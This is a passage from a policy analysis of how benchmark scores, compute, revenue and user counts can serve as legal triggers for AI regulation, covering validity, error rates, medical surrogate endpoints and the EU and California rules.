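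In the audit plan that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would see confidential material under strict agreements, company boards and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. For a secret benchmark, reviewers with security clearance who don't work for the NSA could check the questions and hear appeals. The government could also publish old questions once it has replaced them, so that outsiders could at least judge the quality of earlier editions.

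Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. A trigger could have a similar condition. For instance, Magic's policy could have required a new cut-off as soon as a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, which happened about a year after Magic published the policy.

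## How a trigger should be validated

An expiry condition works only if somebody has written down the trigger's assumptions and checked them at least once. Researchers in psychology and education call this kind of checking validation. They define validity as the extent to which evidence and theory justify interpreting a score in a certain way for a certain purpose. In a founding paper on the subject, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same benchmark can therefore be good evidence for one rule and poor evidence for another.

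### Four kinds of validity

Suppose a rule covers any model that can exploit at least 70 of 100 test programs with known flaws. Each kind of validity raises a different question about this rule:

| Kind of validity | Question about the cyber trigger | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the 100 programs cover the kinds of software and the stages of an attack that the rule is about? | Experts compare the tasks with a list of attack stages |
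| Construct | Does the score reflect skill at attacking software, and not memorised flaws or a generous token limit? | Scores agree with other cyber tests and less closely with unrelated tests |
| Criterion | Do models above 70% give experts more help in breaking into realistic networks than models below it? | A comparison with an independent measure of the target |
| Consequential | What does the rule change once it applies? | Records of attacks, costs and developers' behaviour before and after |

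*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adds external validity, or whether a result holds in other settings. For the cyber trigger, these include different harnesses and models that don't exist yet.

Their main advice is to match the evidence to the claim. A high score on GPQA, the set of science questions in the JRC composite, is fairly direct evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts in those subjects wrote the questions. That the model can reason in general is a much broader claim, and it requires evidence about what reasoning consists of and whether other tests of it agree.

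A legislature could try to avoid the problem by defining the class narrowly as "models that exploit 70 of these 100 programs". This rule would be easy to apply, but the test score alone would not justify the duties it triggers, such as providing early access to the model. Those duties are justified only if such models are dangerous, which is a broader claim than the definition makes.

Salaudeen and colleagues also draw on Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that a test can be valid for a practical use even if nobody agrees on what it measures, provided that it reliably predicts the relevant outcome. By that standard, regulators could use a score that predicts danger without settling what "capability" is. But past results can only show that the score works for the kinds of model that produced them. Without some idea of why the score predicts danger, regulators have little reason to expect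 it to do so for a model trained in a new way.

It also helps to define what a test should measure before choosing one. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements themselves. In their view, AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. The public text of Executive Order 14409 likewise goes from "advanced cyber capabilities" to a process for benchmarking them without defining them, though the classified documents may contain a definition.

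### What reviews of benchmarks found

Regulators who want to use an existing benchmark will often find little evidence that it is valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced the 46,114 to 2,189, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read the remaining papers to make the final selection.

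| What the benchmark papers contained | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 31.2% matters most for criterion validity, because a trigger depends on scores that carry over to real use. The 16.0% matters for models near the cut-off, where a regulator can't judge a score without knowing its margin of error. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks consisted of complete real-world tasks.

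These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities. The reviewers recorded what each paper contained, so a poorly documented benchmark may still be a good test.

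*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. The reviewers started with well-cited papers about problems with benchmarks and followed the citations in both directions. The criticisms range from poor documentation and leaked test questions to commercial incentives and the gaming of results. Because the reviewers looked for criticism, the collection can show which problems researchers know about but not how common those problems are.

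Eriksson and colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre, which also published the composite proposal, and Eriksson helped edit that study. Their review argues that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test. Hobbhahn and colleagues refer readers to the review in a footnote, but their own criteria for choosing a benchmark are mostly practical. They want it to be well known, general, public, cheap and not yet saturated. None of the criteria requires evidence that the scores predict anything outside the test.

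*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) assessed validity directly by testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysing the 48 that gave usable results. It applied an idea from 1959 that two tests of the same thing should rank people similarly (convergent validity), while tests of different things should agree less (discriminant validity).

Capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Scores on reasoning tests correlated with one another, but they correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge tests. This is expected if a general factor dominates the scores, and Desai and colleagues did not remove that factor before comparing them. The finding supports using a composite score to measure general capability for a trigger, but it also means that a regulator can't infer a particular ability from a benchmark's label.

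Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often ranked the models quite differently even when they shared a label such as "refusal" or "bias", with some correlations near or below zero. The tests may still be sound, because bias takes many forms and a model may show one without another. But two regulators who chose different reputable bias benchmarks could classify the same models differently.

The bias benchmark BBQ seems to measure something other than bias. For example, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then be asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may be bad at working out what follows from a text. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is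 often the only bias test that developers report when they release a model.

Benchmarks also tended to agree if they had the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model. Sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as measuring the same concept. A regulator who sees two tests agree should therefore check whether the agreement comes only from a shared format. All the tests in the study consist of single questions and answers, so it is unclear whether the same is true of agentic tests, which matter most for cyber risk.

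### Stable rankings can still be wrong

The JRC study contains the most detailed published checks of a composite meant for a legal class. Hobbhahn and colleagues changed the data in several ways, recalculated the composite, and compared the new order of the 33 models with the original one. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

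A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means half the pairs have switched. Removing MMLU-Pro gives a value of 0.913, which means about 23 of the 528 pairs switched.

The other tests gave similar results. Removing two benchmarks at once lowered τ to between 0.80 and 0.88. When the researchers recalculated the weights from only three randomly chosen models, the average τ was still 0.81. They call the analysis preliminary but judge the method "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes".

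That conclusion is too strong. These checks compare the ranking with a slightly altered version of itself, and two such rankings will largely agree whatever the benchmarks measure. If the four benchmarks were unrelated and equally weighted, the sum of all four would still have a correlation of √(3/4), or 0.87, with the sum of any three. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a τ of 0.67. The observed 0.913 should be compared with this baseline, not with 0. It is still well above 0.67, which confirms that the benchmarks have something in common.

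A high τ also doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same. The last column of the table shows which models would change class, with GPT-4o as the reference, if an official dropped one benchmark and left the other three coefficients as they are:

| Benchmark removed | τ | Pairs that switched | Change to the nine-model class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 23 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini enter |
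| GPQA-diamond | 0.928 | 19 | Mistral Large enters |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.920 | 21 | Qwen2.5-72B leaves |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 18 | Mistral Large enters |

The study recalculated the weights after each removal, which could change the closest of these cases. Every removal still changes the class, even though only about 4% of pairs switch.

Stability testing could not have shown whether the nine models are the right ones. That would take a second source of information about the models, such as results from experts who tried to do harm with them.

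### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Medicine has standard measures for how well a test sorts people, and they apply to triggers with little change. A trigger's sensitivity is the share it flags of the systems that belong in the class. Its specificity is the share it does not flag of the systems that don't belong. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged systems that belong in the class.

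Imagine 100 models, 10 of which belong in the class, and a trigger with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Belongs in the class | Doesn't belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Below the cut-off | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The trigger flags 8 of the 10 models it is meant to catch, but it also flags 9 others, so its positive predictive value is 47% (8 of 17). More than half of the developers with new duties are ones the rule wasn't meant for.

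The predictive value depends on what share of models belong in the category. It would be 73% if 10 of 40 models belonged, but about 14% if 2 of 100 did. A regulator therefore can't apply the predictive value from one group of models to another. The value will also fall as harmless models make up more of the market, even if the test doesn't change.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary for the same reason. The trigger in the table classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly, but a rule that put no model in the class would classify 90 correctly, even though it would miss all 10 that belong in it.

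A regulator also has to estimate these rates from very few models. If a trigger finds 8 of the 10 models that belong in the class, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 90%, a regulator would need 29 models that belong in the class and a trigger that found all of them, but the class in the JRC example has only nine members.

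### What each error costs

Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid conclusion if the threshold doesn't fit the consequences of misclassification. So the cut-off should depend on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose the trigger in the example had these results at four possible cut-offs, with the cost of wrongly including one model as the unit:

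| Cut-off | Missed | Wrongly included | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 15 | If a miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 23 | 63 | 123 |
| 70% | 2 | 9 | **19** | 39 | 69 |
| 60% | 1 | 21 | 26 | **36** | 51 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

For the same test, the best cut-off is 70% if a miss is 5 times as bad as a wrong inclusion, 60% if it is 15 times as bad, and 50% if it is 30 times as bad.

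The table follows a simple rule. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a wrong inclusion, the class should include every model whose probability of belonging is at least 1/(1 + *k*), or about 6% when *k* = 15. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 60% is worthwhile because one of the 13 models it adds belongs (7.7%). Lowering it again to 50% adds 20 models, of which one belongs (5%), and this is below the 6% minimum.

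No experiment can determine *k*, because it depends on how legislators weigh a possible attack on hospitals against delays and paperwork for developers. Legislators can still state it openly, and those in the EU have a legal reason to consider it because proportionality is a binding principle there. The abstract of *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the regulator's task as getting meaningful information about risks without placing an excessive burden on providers. A light duty, such as notifying an office, keeps *k* high, while a ban on release lowers it and so calls for a higher cut-off.

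### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. It can take years to find out whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involves irregular heartbeats. Patients with frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice in the late 1980s. Patients entered the main comparison only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats, and were then randomly assigned to stay on it or take a placebo. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients died during an average follow-up of about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on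 placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate.

Irregular heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but it was wrong to assume that anything that changed the heartbeats would change the risk of death to match. The drugs also affected the heart in another way, which the surrogate did not capture.

In 1989, the year in which the trial's organisers stopped those two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making* sets out, the key condition is that the surrogate captures the whole dependence of the outcome on the treatment:

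risk of death, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of death, given the surrogate alone

So if two patients have the same surrogate values, the treatment each received should make no difference to their risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome.

Researchers found the condition hard to use. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a single trial usually has too few patients to verify it. A trial that is too small can miss a remaining effect of the treatment. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that the criteria may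 have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

He and other statisticians had developed a less demanding method that combines many trials. For each trial, they estimate the drug's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, then check whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. If the trials lie close to a line when these two effects are plotted against each other, a similar new drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its benefit reasonably well. Another approach, principal stratification, requires that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate.

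### What carries over to AI

A benchmark score corresponds to the surrogate, the harm or dangerous ability to the outcome, and the training method to the treatment. Prentice's condition then gives a useful test for triggers. Among models with the same score, the training method should not help a regulator predict how dangerous a model is. The trigger fails if distilled models turn out to be less dangerous than other models with the same score, or if models with extra training on hacking turn out to be more dangerous.

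CAST also warns against relying on correlations between existing models. A score may track danger well while developers improve their models in the usual ways, but stop tracking it when somebody trains on the test questions or finds a new method. The comparison across trials suggests that a regulator could get better evidence by recording how much each model update changes the benchmark score and how much it changes what experts can achieve with the model. If large gains in the score regularly accompany large gains for the experts, across several developers and training methods, the regulator has some reason to trust the score for the next update.

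AI provides much less data than medicine, however. CAST recorded 89 deaths among 1,498 patients, enough to reveal a clear effect within a year. Severe harms from AI are rare, and nobody wants to wait for enough of them to calculate a correlation. There are also few models, and those from one developer share data and methods, so ten of them provide much less information than ten unrelated patients. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by treating their 31 model families, not their 53 individual models, as the units when they calculated margins of error.

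A medical trial can check a proxy measure against deaths, which are easy to identify. A regulator would usually have to check a benchmark against another proxy, such as the judgement of expert testers, and both could be wrong in the same direction. A developer may also benefit from a low score, a problem that does not arise when measuring a patient's heart.

AI researchers can copy a model, change one thing and test both versions, which doctors can't do with a patient. For example, a laboratory could train one copy on the benchmark's questions and another on general hacking techniques, then see whether expert testers can do more with either copy than with the original. If the first copy's score rises by 20 points and the testers notice no difference, the score can rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Such experiments would test the trigger's assumptions in weeks without harming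 the public.

### A procedure for validating a trigger

No complete procedure for validating AI triggers seems to exist. The steps below combine published advice with additions marked "synthesis", which do not come from the cited works.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the target and the level at which the class begins | Wallach and colleagues; Bean and colleagues |
| 2. Choose a reference standard | Criterion validity, as in Salaudeen and colleagues; the options for AI are synthesis |
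| 3. Fix the cut-off, test conditions and acceptable error rates in advance | Synthesis |
| 4. Test later models and deliberately chosen atypical ones | Synthesis, by analogy with surrogate endpoints |
| 5. Report errors near the cut-off separately | Uncertainty estimates from Bean and colleagues; the separate count is synthesis |
| 6. Publish anomalies | Error analysis from Bean and colleagues; the duty to publish is synthesis |
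| 7. Set conditions for withdrawal | Synthesis, adapting Brundage and colleagues' idea of audit findings that expire |

**Defining the target.** "Advanced cyber capability" is too vague to test. A usable definition might be that a programmer with no experience carrying out cyberattacks can use the model to take over a test network of a stated design within a week, in at least half of attempts. People can disagree with this definition but still test whether a model meets it.

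There are three main candidates for the reference standard, and each has a serious weakness. Expert red-teaming can cover many kinds of attack, but the result depends on who the experts are and how long they have. Uplift trials, such as Hong and colleagues' experiment with novices in a biology laboratory, measure how much a model helps people in practice, but they are slow and may be too small to detect an important effect. Incident reports record real harm, but they come too late and include only what somebody noticed and reported. A sensible choice would be red-teaming for most models, with an occasional trial to check the experts' judgements. The experts shouldn't know a model's benchmark score, since it could influence how hard they try.

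The regulator must also apply the reference standard to some models below the cut-off. This step is easy to neglect because no duties apply to those models and red-teaming is expensive. If experts had examined only the 17 flagged models in the earlier example, they would not have found the 2 that the trigger missed. A random sample of 20 of the 83 models below the cut-off would have only a 43% chance of including at least one of those 2. It would be better to examine all the models just below the cut-off and a random sample of the rest.

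The regulator should write down the cut-off, the harness, the token limit, the scoring rule and the highest acceptable error rates before seeing the reference results. An official who already knew which models the experts found dangerous could choose whichever reference model made the trigger look more accurate. The trigger would then be less accurate on later models than it had seemed.

**Later and atypical models.** The final check should use models that played no part in setting the trigger. Some should be a representative sample of new releases, so that the regulator can estimate error rates. Others should be models that the trigger seems likely to misclassify, including a distilled model, a narrow specialist, a model trained heavily on similar tests, and a reasoning model that writes very long answers, like DeepSeek-R1. The regulator should report the results for this second group separately,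 because mixing them with the representative sample would make the error rates look worse than they are in normal use.

**Errors near the cut-off.** The trigger in the example misclassifies 11 of 100 models. If 20 models score within 10 points of the cut-off and account for 9 of the errors, the error rate is 45% for those models and 2.5% for the other 80. The overall rate of 11% would understate the error rate near the cut-off and overstate it elsewhere. A high rate near the cut-off is a reason to examine those models individually before imposing an expensive duty.

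A regulator should publish any result that looks wrong, such as a score below chance, a large gap between scores from two harnesses, or a model that experts find much more dangerous than its score suggests. Hobbhahn and colleagues set a good example by explaining R1's failure rather than dropping the model from their table.

A classified benchmark is harder to publish. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards under Executive Order 14409. The centres' staff already work in secure facilities, they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, and the agencies would still make the final decision. Their experts could catch errors. But the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less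 independent of the government than of the companies.

**Withdrawal.** The regulator should decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop using the trigger. It could stop if experts find two dangerous models below the cut-off within a year, for example, or if an audit finds that more than a tenth of the test questions are faulty. A cut-off can go out of date within months, so the regulator should also repeat the comparison with the reference standard on a fixed schedule. Duties should still apply to dangerous models after the trigger is withdrawn, so the regulator could temporarily use a lower cut-off or have experts decide case by case.

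### Is this too much to ask?

A regulator could reasonably object that nobody would ever finish this procedure. The 29 dangerous models needed to demonstrate a sensitivity of 90% might take years to appear, and by then the benchmark would be obsolete. Even a trigger that flagged nine out of nine would only rule out a sensitivity below about 72%. Meanwhile, dangerous models would be on the market with no rule in place.

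The objection is right about the statistics, and triggers for AI will probably never have evidence as strong as that for the best surrogate endpoints in medicine. But most of the steps don't depend on large numbers. Writing down a definition takes little effort, and a single well-chosen atypical model can expose a serious fault, as R1 did in the JRC's tests. Bean and colleagues likewise don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they want its makers to explain what they skipped.

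Salaudeen and colleagues hold that imperfect measurements can still support narrower claims. A trigger that has passed only the first few steps could justify a claim such as "this model deserves a closer look", and a duty to notify the regulator or allow further tests, but not keeping a model off the market. Legislators could attach heavier duties to the trigger as evidence about it accumulates.

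### How far existing triggers have got

The central test of a trigger is to compare its classifications with a reference standard on models that were not used to set the trigger. No existing trigger is publicly known to have passed this test.

| Step | AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | JRC composite (a proposal) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Defined, but relative to the most advanced models | Same as the AI Act | Cyber capability; any precise definition is secret |
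| Reference standard | None published | None | Not public |
| Cut-off fixed in advance | Yes | No, the authors call their choice arbitrary | Not public |
| Later and atypical models | No published comparison with a reference standard | None | Not public |
| Errors near the cut-off | Not reported | Not reported | Not public |
| Anomalies | No systematic record | R1 reported, other odd scores not explained | Not public |
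| Withdrawal | The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it, with no stated test | Review every six months, with no stated test | Not public |

The closest thing to a check of the European compute threshold is Epoch AI's comparison of compute with benchmark scores for seven models, which includes no data on how dangerous the models are. The NSA may well have tested its benchmark against the judgement of its own hackers, who would be an excellent reference standard, but it has published nothing that shows whether it did.

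Developers may already hold much of the missing data, since companies such as OpenAI use both benchmarks and expert red-teaming. If they gave regulators both sets of results for every model, including those they judged harmless, the regulators could begin to check how often benchmark scores match the experts' judgments. Regulators would need to repeat some of the expert tests themselves, because the experts would often have known the scores and the companies have an interest in the outcome.

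## Rules that use more than one factor

Nobody has publicly shown that any trigger sorts models correctly, so a regulator may prefer to combine several imperfect measures. How it combines them matters as much as which ones it picks. With the same two tests, for example, a regulator could select 7 of 100 models by requiring a model to meet both, or 27 by requiring it to meet at least one.

### Either, both or a weighted sum

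Suppose a regulator has two tests for the same danger, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the tests' errors are independent. If the regulator classifies a model as dangerous when either test flags it, the rule misses a dangerous model only when both tests do. This happens for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models, so sensitivity rises to 96%. But specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, because a harmless model is classified correctly only when neither test flags it.

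Requiring a flag from both tests produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and specificity rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%.

The regulator could also add the two scores and set one cut-off for the total. The error rates then depend on how the scores are distributed. If scores are normally distributed, with the same spread among dangerous and harmless models, the averages of the two groups are 2.12 standard deviations apart on each test. On the total, they are √2 times as far apart, or 3.00 standard deviations. A cut-off that keeps specificity at 90% then gives a sensitivity of about 96%.

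The table applies these rates to 100 models, of which 10 belong in the class:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly included | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Either test | 96% | 81% | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Both tests | 64% | 99% | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the scores | 96% | 90% | 9.6 | 9.0 |

The sum does best because it keeps the size of each score, while a yes-or-no result treats a model that misses the cut-off by one point the same as one that misses it by forty. But this advantage depends on both tests measuring the same thing. If one measures hacking and the other biology, a model that excels at hacking and knows no biology gets a middling total, even though it may be dangerous.

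A rule that applies when a model meets either condition suits a class meant to cover several separate dangers. A rule that requires both conditions suits cases where the harm requires two abilities at once, or where the duty is so heavy that wrongly including a model is worse than wrongly leaving one out.

### When both tests miss the same models

These figures assume independent errors, and real tests rarely make them. If each test misses a share *q* of the dangerous models, and the correlation between their misses is *φ*, the share that both miss is:

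*q*² + *φq*(1 − *q*)

Suppose there are 100 dangerous models and each test misses 20 of them. If the tests' errors are independent, both tests miss only 4, so the "either" rule has a sensitivity of 96%. Now suppose that 10 of the 100 are atypical models that neither test can detect, and that each test independently misses another 10 of the remaining 90. Both tests then miss those 10 and about one other model (the correlation between their errors, *φ*, is 0.44), and the rule's sensitivity falls to 89%.

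A third test with the same blind spot would barely help, because it would also miss the 10 atypical systems. If the tests' errors were independent, a third test would cut the number missed to fewer than one. The sensitivity of the summed scores also drops, from 96% to about 85%, if the two scores have a correlation of 0.7 within each group. This is not much better than a single test.

A token limit can create this kind of blind spot because it affects every benchmark that a laboratory runs with the same settings. In a safety test, a grader may record an answer as harmless if the limit cuts it off before the dangerous instructions. A regulator who added a safety benchmark to catch models that the capability benchmark missed could therefore still miss them.

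Training compute seems a better factor to combine with a benchmark score, since a token limit can't change it. But DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below both thresholds. It was below the European compute threshold because DeepSeek trained its models efficiently, and below the JRC cut-off because the token limit cut its answers short. The two errors may be related. Reasoning models gain more capability from a given amount of training compute and also write longer answers, so the same change in training methods makes both errors more likely.

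### The EU's presumption and its exits

The AI Act comes closest to an "either" rule. A model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act leaves room for human judgement about models both above and below that threshold.

Under Article 52, a provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting, with its notification, arguments that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. A company like Meta could use this process to contest the classification of a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute but scored modestly.

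In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or estimates of its cost, duration or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
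- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex doesn't weight these criteria, so the Commission decides how much each one counts. Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

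The rebuttal probably corrects false positives better than designation corrects false negatives. A company wrongly included by the threshold wants to get out and has the best information about its model, whereas one wrongly left out has no reason to report itself, so someone at the Commission or on the panel has to notice the error. A rebuttal based on benchmark results also rewards a low score, so the Commission should be more suspicious of a low score in a rebuttal than in an advertisement.

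### Adding safety benchmarks

Two more studies in the Joint Research Centre's collection propose factors to consider alongside capability. As with the composite, their conclusions are the authors', not the Commission's.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that uses both capability and safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks measure harmful tendencies, for example by counting how often a model complies with dangerous requests. Vanschoren, who also worked on the composite, argues that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk and that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack.

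The study doesn't specify whether a model must meet both criteria or only one. It would classify models on "a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, which suggests both. But it also proposes using safety benchmarks to identify dangerous models that are not among the strongest, which only an "either" rule could do. With the error rates above, a "both" rule would put 7 models in the class, and an "either" rule would put 27.

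The testing procedure that Vanschoren recommends is closer to "both", with a bypass:

1. Every general-purpose model takes cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control.
2. A model continues to the expensive safety tests if it passes the capability threshold, raises a red flag in the quick checks, or is meant for a high-risk domain such as medical diagnosis.

This saves money, and the bypass catches some models that a screen based only on capability would miss. The rule would still miss a weak general model that is unusually good at hacking, since the quick checks don't cover hacking. Vanschoren leaves the thresholds to a group of experts.

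Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the tests in AI Luminate, an open set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons. A strict cut-off could therefore put a large part of the market in the class. He also expects fixed tests to miss some harmful behaviour and wants human red-teaming alongside them.

### Counting users

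The other study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), addresses the last two criteria in Annex XIII. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. The definition excludes people who only read text that a model wrote, because that would include nearly everyone on the internet.

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view has little effect on any single user, but the effects may add up to a shift in public opinion if millions of people use it. The chatbot doesn't need to be a frontier model for this to happen. The researchers think such harms are almost certainly happening already, though they consider them less severe than the possible harms from frontier capabilities.

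Under their proposal, every provider above a certain size would report each month how many people had sent more than a set number of requests to each model. The regulator would add up each model's figures across all the companies that host it. The researchers expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers, and the trigger to be in the millions.

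They reject revenue and staff numbers as the basis for reporting, because a small company can serve many people. They also reject public signs of popularity, such as downloads, which don't show how many people use a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports this indirectly by citing an index in which 14 leading developers averaged only 15% for transparency about how people use their models and the effects of that use, the lowest score of any area.

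A user count is hard to distort with a token limit or a weak harness, so it adds information that a second benchmark wouldn't. But the count applies to one version of a model, and companies replace versions often. A chatbot with 10 million users could stay below a trigger of 5 million if its provider divided them evenly among three versions.

The duties may not suit a popular but mediocre chatbot either. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming and protecting the weights mainly address the dangers of frontier models. The four risks that providers must always assess under the code of practice also arise from a model's capabilities. The provider would face costly duties that do little about the chatbot's political slant, although the general duty to assess and document risks could cover bias.

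### California's revenue condition

In California, most duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers that meet only the compute condition have lighter duties, mainly a transparency report for each model, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

Revenue does not indicate how dangerous a model is. Legislators added the revenue condition to protect small companies, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. The threshold was $100 million at that stage, and they later raised it to $500 million. The condition therefore reduces the number of developers with heavy duties, but it also misses dangerous models from small ones. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges this limit in a finding that models from smaller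 companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, although it could pay for safety tests. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 FLOP or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold. Avoiding the revenue threshold by restructuring should be difficult because, according to the National Law Review, the law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Companies may find it easier to stay below the compute threshold as training methods improve.

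A year after California's law passed, its scope remains unsettled. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions the state faces as it begins to apply the law. California's decisions may carry over to New York and Illinois, which have already adopted similar frameworks.

Governor Newsom's advisers went further the same month. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommend that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* instead describes oversight of every "major" AI company. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to decide whether the rules cover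 small developers.

### Letting the highest factor decide

A September 2026 proposal for sorting AI systems by who may use them takes the "either" rule to its limit. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, define three tiers, from open educational models (Tier 1) to frontier systems that only vetted organisations may use (Tier 3). An independent body would rate each system on four axes, and the highest rating would decide:

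*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>usage and safety</sub>)

The capability axis combines compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. A large training run can raise a system's tier, but a small one can't lower it. The autonomy axis runs from answering single prompts to acquiring resources or starting other agents. The domain axis raises the tier of systems built for fields such as biological design or critical infrastructure. The last axis covers safeguards, and a system whose safeguards are unproven or removable may move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence.

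The main weakness of a weighted sum is that a low rating on one axis can offset a high rating on another. Taking the maximum prevents this but produces many false positives. If each of the four axes wrongly raised 10% of systems to a higher tier, and the errors were independent, 34% of systems would be placed too high (1 − 0.9⁴). Toh and Jain haven't tested the scheme on any models, so its actual error rates are unknown.

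A capability profile keeps the separate ratings instead of combining them into one result. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they demand. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile shows the model's strengths and weaknesses and can help predict how it will do on new questions.

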